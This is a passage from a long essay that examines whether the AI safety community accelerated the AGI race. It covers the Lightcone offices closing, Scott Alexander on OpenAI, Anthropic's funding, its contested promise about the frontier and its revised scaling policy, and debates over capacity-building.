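Habryka inferred from the community's large share of progress that it had made a large difference, but that depends on what the same people would otherwise have done. If, to use invented numbers, worried researchers did 40% of the work towards AGI but three-quarters of them would have gone into AI anyway, the community's ideas would account for 10% of the work, or less if the labs could have hired others instead. One reader named Hinton, Sutskever and Hassabis among the prominent researchers who would have worked on AI without LessWrong. But a share of the research doesn't include the community's help in founding and funding companies, which may have mattered more.

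Habryka's other complaints have little to do with the race. The main one was about FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 after misusing its customers' money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and had been a major donor to the community. Habryka did not think FTX was much of an exception, because he saw the same loose attitude to honesty elsewhere in the community. He also disliked its concern with reputation and its status hierarchy, and he regretted having kept interesting but socially awkward people out of the offices.

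He said the FTX collapse gave "a substantial boost" to his loss of trust. But he had written his list of worries, including the claim about progress towards AGI, in October 2022. Neither the collapse nor ChatGPT can have given him the idea, because both came later. He also wrote that people who feel alienated as their surroundings become more professional often invent fancy reasons for preferring the old ways, and that he might have done the same with some of his list.

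Pace, by contrast, wanted to move on mainly because he thought the team could do something better with its time. Members had started few new projects together, and he found it hard to experiment with an office once people depended on it. He also resented that the community's resources went to organisations such as FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic while others he admired had closed or lacked support. He expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying, so money was not the problem.

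### What readers objected

Some readers didn't see how an office had contributed to the race. One pointed out that the community had influenced OpenAI's creation more than seven years earlier, and asked what it was doing now that could be so harmful. A co-author replied that FTX had collapsed within the last six months, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at the centre of an "extremely bad AI arms race", and that "a huge component" of the offices was causing people to work at those companies. If that is right, the harm was still going on. The post doesn't give the number of members who took such jobs, but its authors knew the members well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a failing of their own project.

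The same reader then asked why Lightcone had not filtered its members. The reader recruited people to AI safety in France, where newcomers wanted to work on alignment or slow the labs down, and felt unfairly accused by vague attacks on recruiting. The reader said it would be better to name whoever was doing the damage. The authors replied that Lightcone had set out to serve effective altruists as a community and could not decide on its own who belonged. They compared themselves to a well-run branch that helps keep a company going while its chief executive steals money.

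This reply is only partly convincing, because Pace did decide whom to invite. By his own account, he had spent the past year judging people mostly by whether they were in good standing with the wider community, even as he lost faith in that standard. Lightcone later moved much closer to the reader's proposal when it opened Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that charges for most things. Lighthaven has 10 to 20 permanent residents, while the offices had given more than 100 people near-permanent access. When a reader asked in the later comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* why this was any better, the team described Lighthaven as "a lot more curated". The team said it had never given up on shared spaces but had come to regret investing in that particular community.

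Another reader, posting as Noosphere89, thought Habryka and Pace were too gloomy about alignment. This reader had cut their estimate of the chance of disaster from 80% to between 1% and 10%, partly because of experiments in which researchers used human preferences from the start of a model's training instead of adding them at the end. On this view, if researchers can solve alignment by trial and error, an office that trained and connected them had probably done a lot of good.

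A sceptic replied that alignment could turn out to be easy without Lightcone having helped. Someone else then reconstructed the argument more carefully. If alignment is fairly easy, extra researchers achieve enough to justify some acceleration, but if it is very hard, they achieve little and the acceleration happens anyway. The disagreement was therefore about whether the community had done more good than harm, and Noosphere89's optimism does not show that the community had not sped AI up.

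The closure may have changed little. One reader believed that the organisations based in the offices had raised money from the same funders for a new office within weeks. The argument that someone else would have done it anyway can also apply to stopping work, since others may continue it.

### Years or weeks?

Readers also argued over how much the community had sped up AI. Their estimates covered everything it had done since the beginning, so they were much larger than the weeks that Habryka and Christiano had attributed to ChatGPT. One commenter, who was "very angry about what happened", put the acceleration at around five years. Another remembered Habryka suggesting more than a decade, and someone replied that an acceleration that large had only about a 3% chance of being right.

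The commenter who recalled the ten-year estimate thought the true figure was smaller. The community might have started serious AGI research ten years early without bringing AGI itself ten years closer. Without the community, video games would still have created demand for fast graphics processors, and as chips became cheaper, someone would have tried training large models on them. The commenter expected that world to reach AGI less than four years after ours, with even less concern for safety. On this view, the community had brought AGI a few years closer but had also given the field several leading labs that at least claimed to care about safety.

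A member of the team that had revived LessWrong in 2017 was surprised that anyone thought only five years had been lost, having assumed that people meant 10 to 40. This person would not have given up the whole history of LessWrong to get five years back, and thought that without the site people would have put perhaps a hundredth as much direct effort into the problem. Nobody offered evidence that could settle these numbers. But the argument about cheap chips sets a rough limit on the years lost, since a delay of several decades is hard to explain unless hardware had also stopped improving.

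### From the community to the labs

Someone might read LessWrong, take a course, get a grant, work for a few months among alignment researchers at the offices in Berkeley, and then apply to a lab. SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, brought many people to the offices for two and a half months at a time. One of them said they learned more than three times as fast because they could talk to other researchers there.

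The labs benefited from this training without paying for most of it. Habryka thought they also had a reason to describe the same research as both alignment and capabilities work, because doing so won them credit with effective altruists, who had "a surprisingly strong talent pool". Pace also worried about the recruits, many of whom he thought mainly wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or trying to learn what the community rewarded.

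How much harm the route did depends on what people did once they arrived. Habryka estimated that about 70% of the field's money and full-time staff went into making alignment look legitimate, for instance by persuading other AI researchers to take it seriously. He thought this work had some value, but that it was unhealthy for most of a field to be doing it. Another commenter put the figure at 10% to 20%.

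Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said his company's alignment teams spent about 10% of their effort that way, and perhaps 20% during one project. Habryka remembered Shah describing most of the teams' work in those terms. Shah thought he had probably been talking about that one project, and Habryka accepted that he might have misunderstood. Another commenter suggested that people were counting different groups, since Habryka included students on grants and Anthropic's capabilities staff. Habryka's 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about what safety researchers did at the labs. A lower figure would not disprove the charge against them either, because sincere alignment research can also improve a product, as RLHF did.

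The careers organisation 80,000 Hours faced a similar complaint because its job board listed openings at the labs. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team, asked it to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. It kept some, but only those directly concerned with safety or security, and said that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. This would keep the board from sending people straight into capabilities work, but OpenAI would still gain staff and some respectability from the listings.

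### Alexander and the oil company

Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in late February 2023. Alexander (2023) replied in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, and RealClearBooks (2023) ran an excerpt on March 2. Alexander asked readers to imagine a statement from ExxonMobil that calls preventing climate change its core value. In it, the company promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, but it does not apologise for decades of selling oil or plan to stop.

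He acknowledged that a weak chatbot may hurt nobody, whereas every half-degree of warming does harm. But he argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they use up the years left for alignment research. Over the previous year, the forecast for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from around 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty.

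Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. The comparison is also weak because forecasts can change without AI progress speeding up. People also learned from ChatGPT how far AI had already come, so some of the twelve-year change was a correction to forecasts that had been too long.

OpenAI defended its releases by arguing that releasing systems gradually gives society time to adapt. Alexander replied that a company that believed this would release a system, wait until people had adjusted to it and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

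He guessed that OpenAI had better arguments than the ones it had published. Besides the overhang argument, he imagined its staff reasoning that a careful company with a two-year lead should save that time for a pause once dangerous systems exist, because a pause is more useful when researchers can study those systems. They might also hope that faster progress would cause an early, limited accident that frightened governments into acting years, rather than months, before the worst danger.

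Alexander doubted that any lead would last that long. Within months of OpenAI's advances in language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models, and small companies soon matched its image generator. The alignment researchers he spoke to already had more than enough to study. The plan also relied on companies that were already racing to behave responsibly later, when far more money would be at stake. His evidence about leads also weakens the case of anyone in the community who supported a lab to keep careful people ahead.

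But Alexander was accusing OpenAI, not the community. He wrote that alignment researchers in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race and hoped to let DeepMind go slowly, until Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan". His account leaves out DeepMind's existing rivals and the community's role in funding and staffing OpenAI. He came closest to self-criticism when he compared OpenAI with FTX. He wished he had been more suspicious of a likeable founder named Sam who ran an aggressive company, said all the right things and had praised his blog.

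Alexander still recommended thanking OpenAI for its promises and trying to hold it to them. In its charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Alexander wanted to know who would decide when a project had come that close. So even after comparing OpenAI to an oil company, he preferred cooperation to the open conflict that Habryka had said was worth it.

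The bluntest version of the charge appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*. One commenter wrote, "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside, the AI Safety community has created the AGI race". As evidence, the commenter said that ChatGPT had given people a compelling reason to pour money into AI, and that a Peking University professor had just urged a Chinese Communist Party conference to go all-in to beat the United States to AGI. Both points suggest that ChatGPT intensified the race, but showing that the safety community created it would require the counterfactuals the commenter set aside. Another reader thought effective altruists might have to give up their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and treat the companies as the danger.

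## 2021 to 2026: Anthropic, its funders and the promise not to push the frontier

In 2023 no leading AI company had closer ties to the community than Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, founded it at the beginning of 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. The founders have usually said they left OpenAI because of a disagreement about safety. Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, accepts this but thinks the split was also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. She reports that he and others had complained about Altman to members of OpenAI's board. In their view, Altman had already decided on the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 while letting objectors believe they still had a say.

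The group was also in a hurry, because its members expected the cost of training a leading model to keep rising and soon make a rival company unaffordable. "We're on a clock", one of the people involved told Hao. So even before Anthropic existed, at least some of them were thinking about how to keep up with OpenAI.

### The first investors

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Tallinn, who had already invested in DeepMind, led the round. Moskovitz also invested, reportedly on the advice of Karnofsky, who had arranged the OpenAI grant and was by then married to Daniela Amodei. The other investors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The round was about four times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, although these investors received shares in return.

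About a year later Anthropic raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed later in 2022, led this round, and two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part. FTX put in $500 million for non-voting shares, which was 86% of this round and 71% of the two rounds together. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time.

The community therefore supplied most of Anthropic's early money. Tallinn does not think this sped anything up. He has said that well-known AI founders "have no trouble raising funds", and that venture capital firms would otherwise probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the founders. He thinks Amodei and the other founders simply did not want investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He said that pointing to "aligned" investors may have helped them recruit, though he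 wasn't sure.

His argument is strongest for the first round, since Amodei had just produced GPT-3 and could have interested many investors. FTX's $500 million would have been harder to replace, because Anthropic had no product in early 2022 and investors had not yet seen from ChatGPT how much a chatbot could earn. A venture capital firm might have offered less money or asked for a product sooner. Less money would have slowed Anthropic's research, but pressure for a product would have brought Claude to the public earlier, so it is hard to say whether FTX's money sped up or slowed the race.

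Tallinn describes his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". If AI advances quickly, his shares gain value just when safety work most needs donations. But shares in a private company are hard to sell. When a commenter asked about limits on his giving, Tallinn named a lack of ready money and the price of cryptocurrency as causes.

He is less sure that the investment was good overall. He discussed it with Yudkowsky and Soares around that time, and said the risk of signalling approval "definitely gave me a pause". He still does not think a world in which he declined would be "obviously better", though he added that the difference may not have shown yet. He wrote that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning that he cannot tell whether the safety work he paid for made up for the progress he also paid for.

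Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in its favour. Tallinn accepted that Dai's refusal pointed to a fair criticism of his own decision to invest. Under functional decision theory, people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. If every worried investor assumes that somebody else would fund the company anyway, they may all end up funding it. Dai did not rely on this theory, because he suspects few people reason alike enough for it to apply. His worry about bias does not depend on the theory, and it applies to anyone in the community who held Anthropic shares and was also expected to judge the company's conduct.

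### Why the founders wanted large models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety researchers need the most capable models. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to study how methods and risks change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, showing this convincingly will take evidence that small models probably can't provide.

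Christiano's work at OpenAI had already given the second reason some support, because methods such as debate needed far stronger models than he had expected. But all four are reasons for safety researchers to have access to a leading model. They justify founding a company only if the existing companies would have refused that access or ignored the results. The founders also thought it was important to have an organisation that could put safety research into real systems quickly. They had just left OpenAI, where they felt overruled, so they had some grounds for wanting their own.

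Anthropic also considered how hard it might be to make AI safe. If it is easy, the company's work matters less, because a catastrophe was unlikely anyway. If it is hard but possible, the company's research might prevent a catastrophe. If nobody can control powerful AI systems, Anthropic's job is to prove it and "sound the alarm" so that governments can stop their development. This last role is awkward for a company, because its staff would have to recognise that their own product could not be made safe, persuade the world of it, and give up the income that pays for the research. Anthropic admitted that a hopeless situation might look like a hopeful one until very powerful systems existed.

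Anthropic acknowledged the risk in this plan. It wrote that it must not let safety research speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems "far behind the frontier".

Ngo reads the company's first paper about an assistant, from late 2021, as an early sign of where this would lead. Anthropic proposed a general-purpose text assistant as a laboratory for studying alignment, and in Ngo's view it was building the very product it proposed to align. He has a point, because customers also want an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic has been open about this overlap. It uses the category "alignment capabilities" for work that makes models better behaved and is often worth money as well, and it counts RLHF as genuine safety research. But an assistant built for research does not have to become a product, and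 Anthropic did not turn its own into one for about a year.

### What Anthropic promised

Many people in the community believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier, which meant not releasing models clearly more capable than anything its rivals offered. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, they noticed how differently they had understood the company. In the announcement, Anthropic claimed "new industry benchmarks" and said that the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common tests.

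No public document contains such a promise. The closest statement in *Core views on AI safety* is that Anthropic generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic added that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and begun releasing it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. These statements express a wish and describe one past decision. A reader could reasonably expect the company to act the same way again, but it had not said that it would.

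Amodei went a little further in podcast interviews. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" around ChatGPT, but that it had done a lot to stay on the frontier after others changed the situation. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast he said that Anthropic should not be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other companies', but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

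The strongest evidence for a promise comes from private conversations. After the Claude 3 launch, Moskovitz wrote that he had understood Amodei to have committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern then disclosed that he had talked with Amodei at some length in late October 2022 and come away with the same impression. As Gwern understood the plan, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but let the public use only the second-best. It would wait for somebody else to move first and then catch up, to avoid either adding to the race or becoming irrelevant.

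Two such different listeners are unlikely to have invented the same policy. Gwern spoke after reading Moskovitz's account, which may have influenced his memory, but his version is more detailed and fits what Anthropic did next, which was to release two models, Claude 1 and Claude 2, that were weaker than GPT-4. Gwern's conversation also took place a month before ChatGPT's release, when Anthropic had much less to lose by holding back.

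Some Anthropic employees remember it differently. One who had studied the company's strategy before joining said he never took it to be "never advance the state of the art". He had heard that the company would think carefully about releases and advance capabilities for the sake of safety. Others told a LessWrong commenter that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, though the company might have been generally trying to do it a couple of years earlier. A critic replied that another employee had described the belief as widespread in 2022. The first employee said he had seen that person's remarks and that the critic was misreporting them.

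Amodei's pitch to investors also counts against him. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic wanted to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic predicted in the pitch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". One commenter thought Amodei must have misled either the investors or Moskovitz.

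Gwern reconciled the two by arguing that a company can be far ahead in private and still keep its best model off the market. He thought newcomers would give up if they knew the leaders could release something better at any time, much as few firms have tried to compete with Intel and AMD in processors. Others doubted that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised never to offer the best product. Gwern pointed out that OpenAI had raised tens of billions after telling investors to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation".

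Gwern's reconciliation is possible, but a simpler one is that Amodei told Moskovitz and Gwern what he intended in 2022, then changed his mind when ChatGPT changed the market. In that case he broke no written promise. But Anthropic benefited from the belief that it was not racing, which made safety-minded engineers more willing to work there and led some of the community's leaders to defend it. Anthropic could have corrected that impression in a sentence before Claude 3, and apparently did not try. The LessWrong commenter who had raised the issue with employees argued that even an honest misunderstanding would be serious, because Amodei's staff also rely on how reassuring he sounds when they question him.

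By then the company had adopted a different limit. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised stronger safeguards for more capable models, but it could build and release models as good as it liked if those safeguards were in place. Defenders said the policy made the company's new position plain. Gwern concluded that he should have read it more carefully. A critic answered that the policy was equally compatible with staying behind the frontier, and that anyone who believed the earlier promise would have had no reason to think the policy replaced it.

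### From holding back to leading

Keeping Claude private in 2022 is the best evidence that Anthropic's restraint was real. It had a capable assistant at least six months before ChatGPT came out, and it let OpenAI take first place in what became an enormous market. If Anthropic had released Claude that summer, people might now date the boom from then. Waiting was admittedly easier when the company had 40 people, money from sympathetic investors and no paying customers than it would be later.

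In 2023 Anthropic raised a third round of funding, and a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital joined its board. The company also gave Claude a context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, roughly three times what ChatGPT then offered. In October 2024 Anthropic was the first of the large laboratories to release a model that could operate a browser by itself, though the early version worked badly.

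People disagreed about how much Claude 3 had moved the frontier. It scored worse on some tests than an updated GPT-4 that OpenAI had released the previous November. In *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of Anthropic dismissed the launch claims as advertising. The defender argued that being slightly better on a few chosen tests a year after GPT-4 was "hardly a major accelerant", and that a company has to sell desirable products if it wants its safety practices to become the standard. Another reader replied that whether people thought Anthropic was ahead could matter more than whether it was. That seems right, because companies in a race respond to what they think their rivals can do.

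By 2026 that disagreement was no longer reasonable. Whatever Amodei meant in 2022, Anthropic no longer releases only the second-best model. In late September the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 58, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 second, with 56.

Anthropic's scaling policy also changed. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises when it released Claude 4 Opus. The promise concerned ASL-4, one of the higher safety levels in the policy. Anthropic had published the change but discussed it only in a marked-up copy of the policy.

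A much larger revision took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A respectable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops while equally capable rivals carry on, the world gets the same dangerous systems from less careful companies. But Moskovitz and Gwern had understood in 2022 that Anthropic would stay slightly behind and follow, and the new condition almost reverses that. Under the revised policy, Anthropic has to be well ahead before it will stop, which gives its most safety-minded staff a reason to help it pull ahead. The policy also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when companies are most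 tempted to take risks.

For some employees, staying at Anthropic had depended on whether it followed the policy. One who joined in 2021 said he would resign over a severe or wilful violation. After the 2026 revision, a commenter asked him what could still count as a violation if the company could rewrite the policy whenever it became too burdensome. The commenter conceded that Anthropic had followed its own procedure for making changes, but couldn't see why that should matter much.

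### Ellen's case against Anthropic

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run a training programme called AI Safety Camp, made the fullest case against the company in a 2025 essay. In the title, he called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". He argued that they had sped up AI twice, first by scaling the GPT models at OpenAI and then by founding a competitor, and that nothing they did afterwards could make up for either. He acknowledged that the essay was "not a balanced analysis", because Anthropic's staff had already argued the other side.

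For the OpenAI years, Ellen relied mainly on Hao. In April 2019, OpenAI researchers showed an enlarged version of GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the last important doubter at Microsoft, and won him over just enough for the company to invest $1 billion. Ellen inferred that without the push to scale, OpenAI might have run out of computing power. He guessed that OpenAI had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Christiano's estimate of ChatGPT's effect on AGI was far smaller, at one to four weeks, but a chatbot could arrive years early without bringing AGI forward by nearly as much.

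Ellen also saw a pattern in the three companies. Founders who distrust the existing leader raise money and recruit engineers by talking about safety, then come to depend on a technology giant for computing. The community loses faith in them and backs the next group. DeepMind sold itself to Google, OpenAI took Microsoft's money and Anthropic took $8 billion from Amazon. This is his most useful point, because it does not depend on anyone having bad intentions. Each new company needed so much computing that only a few investors could pay for it, and those investors wanted products.

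His evidence on regulation is also strong. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. It applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the amount Anthropic had planned for the model in its 2023 pitch. Anthropic opposed letting the state enforce the rules before any harm had occurred, and preferred to make companies liable afterwards. It gave the bill qualified support only after lawmakers had weakened it. The governor then vetoed the bill. The LessWrong commenter who had questioned employees about the frontier noticed a contradiction. Anthropic said the state shouldn't prescribe a safety plan because nobody yet knew what a good one looked like, but it also wanted a company's liability to depend on how good its plan was.

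The essay also discusses Anthropic's defence contracts and the carbon emissions of its data centres, which have little to do with whether the company sped up AGI but are relevant to how far its leaders should be trusted.

Readers corrected several details. Tallinn pointed out that FTX had not joined Anthropic's first funding round. Ellen had complained that 80,000 Hours still sent engineers to Anthropic, and a reader noted that it listed only jobs at least vaguely related to safety. Ellen also corrected his claim that the trust meant to choose most of Anthropic's directors was short of trustees, after learning that it had four of a possible five. None of these corrections affects his main argument. Ellen acknowledged a larger omission. He had written as if safety researchers alone built the GPT models, although Sutskever officially directed the scaling and Radford had never claimed safety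 as his aim.

The employee who had promised to resign over a serious violation said many of the factual claims were wrong and that he did not consider Hao reliable on Anthropic. He strongly disagreed that the company had published no important safety research, but said he did not have time to answer in detail. He knows a lot that outsiders don't, but he did not say which claims were wrong, so readers could not check them.

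Another commenter attacked the idea that slowing AI down is worth almost any sacrifice. If people who worry about AI refuse to work on capabilities, the commenter argued, the main effect is to leave that work to people who don't worry, and the delay is a smaller effect. The commenter asked how much time they would have to save to make that worthwhile.

Ellen would answer that the builders' care hardly matters, because he believes nobody will ever be able to control an AGI well enough to keep it safe. He gave Anthropic's technical research "little to no weight" for that reason. If he is right, no laboratory can justify itself by its safety work. His essay should therefore persuade people who already share this belief much more than people who think alignment is hard but possible. The second group would need an estimate of what the research has achieved, which Ellen did not try to give.

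Founding Anthropic less clearly counts as acceleration than scaling GPT-3 does. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would have kept improving its models. By leaving, they probably slowed OpenAI, but they also created another AI company, whose effect on the pace of AI increased as it grew. They would have been certain to slow AI only if they had left the field, and few of their defenders think they would have done that.

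### The case for a safety-minded laboratory

Defenders of Anthropic point first to its research. A company that controls a leading model can study it from the inside, change how it is trained and test whether the change worked. Anthropic has funded interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior, and Constitutional AI, which reduces the need for human feedback by having a model judge answers against written principles. A company interested only in sales would probably have done some work on Constitutional AI, since it saves money, but much less on interpretability. Ellen objects that interpretability has not come close to explaining a whole model, and that promoting it made scaling look safer than it was. But research can be valuable before it succeeds, and his first objection applies to most of the alternatives too.

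Such a company can also attract people who would otherwise stay outside the industry. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025 after nearly seven years to help Anthropic design Claude's character. Critics might see his move as another case of the community supplying the industry with talent. Supporters would prefer that someone with his concerns decide how a widely used AI behaves.

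The defence also depends on rivals copying Anthropic's standards, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". OpenAI and DeepMind published comparable scaling policies soon after Anthropic published its own. Christiano, who had recently become an Anthropic trustee, thought good policies of this kind could greatly reduce the risk and would make regulation more likely. He said he would have had serious reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

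Rivals did copy Anthropic's policy, though partly because the British government asked the leading companies for such policies before its AI Safety Summit in late 2023. It is less clear that this did much good. Habryka objected to the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because it implies that responsible scaling is possible and that a company should normally keep scaling. Christiano hoped that voluntary policies would lead to binding ones, but Anthropic resisted SB 1047. Anthropic has also dropped one of its promises, and rivals could copy that decision too.

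A more ambitious defence is that Anthropic draws money away from less careful companies. One commenter thought it was probably good that some of Google's AI spending had gone to Anthropic instead of Google's own teams. Another doubted that Anthropic's existence had made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, and the first conceded much of this. After ChatGPT, investors seem to have had enough money for both companies.

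### Asking the industry to slow down

Defenders have also long argued that a company at the frontier could one day support a slowdown, and that its rivals and governments would listen to it more than to outsiders. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI had begun to help improve itself across the industry, and he proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, companies would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

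The response gave the defenders some of what they had hoped for. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. People at MIRI had asked for a slowdown for years without getting any such promise from Altman. Amodei may not have changed Altman's mind, since Altman had his own reasons to worry by then, but the promise he made matched a competitor's specific commitment.

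ETV Bharat (2026), in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need a general slowdown, citing Meta's own decision to hold back a model. This disagreement is a problem for Amodei's second step, because an agreement among only some companies gives the others a chance to catch up.

The step Anthropic took alone, letting in evaluators, does not slow anything down. Evaluators inside a company can find dangers sooner, and they could later check whether it was keeping an agreement, which would make an agreement easier to reach. But Anthropic can still train models as fast as before. On September 22, ten days after the essay appeared, it launched Claude Opus 5.5, which Artificial Analysis ranked first.

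That launch is consistent with Amodei's call, because he had asked for everyone to slow down together, and a company can want that while refusing to stop alone. The scaling policy had taken the same position since February. But his call required little of Anthropic unless the others accepted it, so the essay is weak evidence of what the company would give up. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic delaying a model it could safely sell because the industry was moving too fast. It did something close to that with the first Claude in 2022, when it was much smaller and had far less to lose.

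## Spring and summer 2026: Would the race have happened anyway?

In March 2026 Asya Bergal published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Capacity-building means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people to work on AI risk. Bergal works on this at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI a grant under its old name. Her team of 11 gave away more than $150 million in 2025, five times the total OpenAI grant.

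Bergal's argument starts from the claim that someone who gets one equally talented friend to work on AI risk for a whole career nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. That depends on people being able to change each other's careers fairly reliably, and Bergal had evidence that they can. In 2023 her team asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. About 60% put a programme or organisation that her team funded among their top four influences, and a quarter named a university group. Her team collected these answers partly to judge its own grants, but 60% is a lot even after a generous discount for that.

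The survey also supports the critics' case, because Bergal's respondents included employees of AI labs. A recruiter who sends a talented friend into work that speeds up AI multiplies harm rather than good. Stronger evidence that the community changes people's careers makes it harder to say that the community had no part in what those people built.

One commenter applied this to the past, writing that the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, "loosely construed", results of capacity-building. The commenter wasn't sure that the foundings should count, but thought that if they did, capacity-building's record was probably "strongly net negative to date".

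Another reply is almost certainly by Oliver Habryka, since Bergal credits him with its reasoning. He found the commenter's conclusion "pretty plausible" but not obvious. If the harms of capacity-building include every lab it helped to start, he argued, its benefits must be counted just as broadly. Those include a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and a place where people now look for ideas about what to do. He thought these benefits could outweigh the harm from acceleration.

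Bergal, who posts as abergal, agreed and went further, crediting the movement with the broader effort to prevent catastrophes. She thought the world would be worse off without it. She also doubted that the acceleration had been large enough to matter much. She thought that without it, society would not have gained much time for useful improvements and would have faced the same risks "more blindly".

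### What the recruits do now

Bergal added that people with no interest in catastrophic risk now put so much money into AI that new programmes can hardly speed it up. That seems right, and it is a reason to fund next year's programmes, but it is little help in judging the harm done by those of the past twenty years.

A reader asked how many recruits go into capabilities research, and another answered with a survey of people who had been through MATS, the training programme that used to send participants to the Lightcone offices. In that survey, 49% were working on alignment or on ways to control AI, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Leaving out the independent researchers, that is 35 people in safety for each one in capabilities. Someone from MATS then gave a lower ratio, eight to one, from longer-term data.

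The same person thought a programme would break even at about one new safety researcher for every 100 new capabilities researchers, though one for every ten "isn't crazy". By either standard, MATS is doing very well. The reasoning is that one more person makes more difference in safety because the field is much smaller. The reader who cited the survey illustrated this with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1.

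But capabilities research would still have 5% more staff. The count also depends on what "safety" includes. One reader objected that work that makes today's models behave well, but would fail on much stronger ones, may mainly speed up capabilities. By that standard, some of the eight counted as safety should be counted as capabilities, along with the one already there.

In the summary of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal says that many of the people now joining larger safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, could do more good by starting or joining capacity-building groups.

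### What was coming without the community

The oldest defence is replaceability, the claim that if one person or group had not done something, another would soon have done it. There is good evidence for this in the case of AI as a whole. A race to build large models needed cheap computing, a method that improves with more computing, and companies rich enough to pay for it, and the AI safety community supplied none of these.

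By the time OpenAI started, video games had created a market for fast graphics processors, AlexNet had led companies to compete for AI researchers, and Google and Facebook had serious AI laboratories. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, which they had designed for translation. It processes all the words in a passage at once during training, so developers can spread the work over many chips.

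With all this available, somebody would eventually have trained a very large language model. It is much harder to say when, because useful ingredients can go unused for years. The main ideas behind AlexNet were decades old by 2012. Google had both the transformer and the hardware, yet OpenAI bet on larger models before Google did.

Some people at OpenAI believed that simply making models larger would work. Few people elsewhere agreed, and many of those who held this belief were worried about AI risk. Amodei argued for scaling in his unreleased 2018 document. In 2019 Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team that AGI might be about six years away, for similar reasons. Ngo, who was there, recalls in *What just happened?* that almost nobody else at DeepMind was sympathetic, apart from Shane Legg. This supports the critics, because it suggests that the safety community supplied the confidence to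 spend money on scale when most of the field lacked it.

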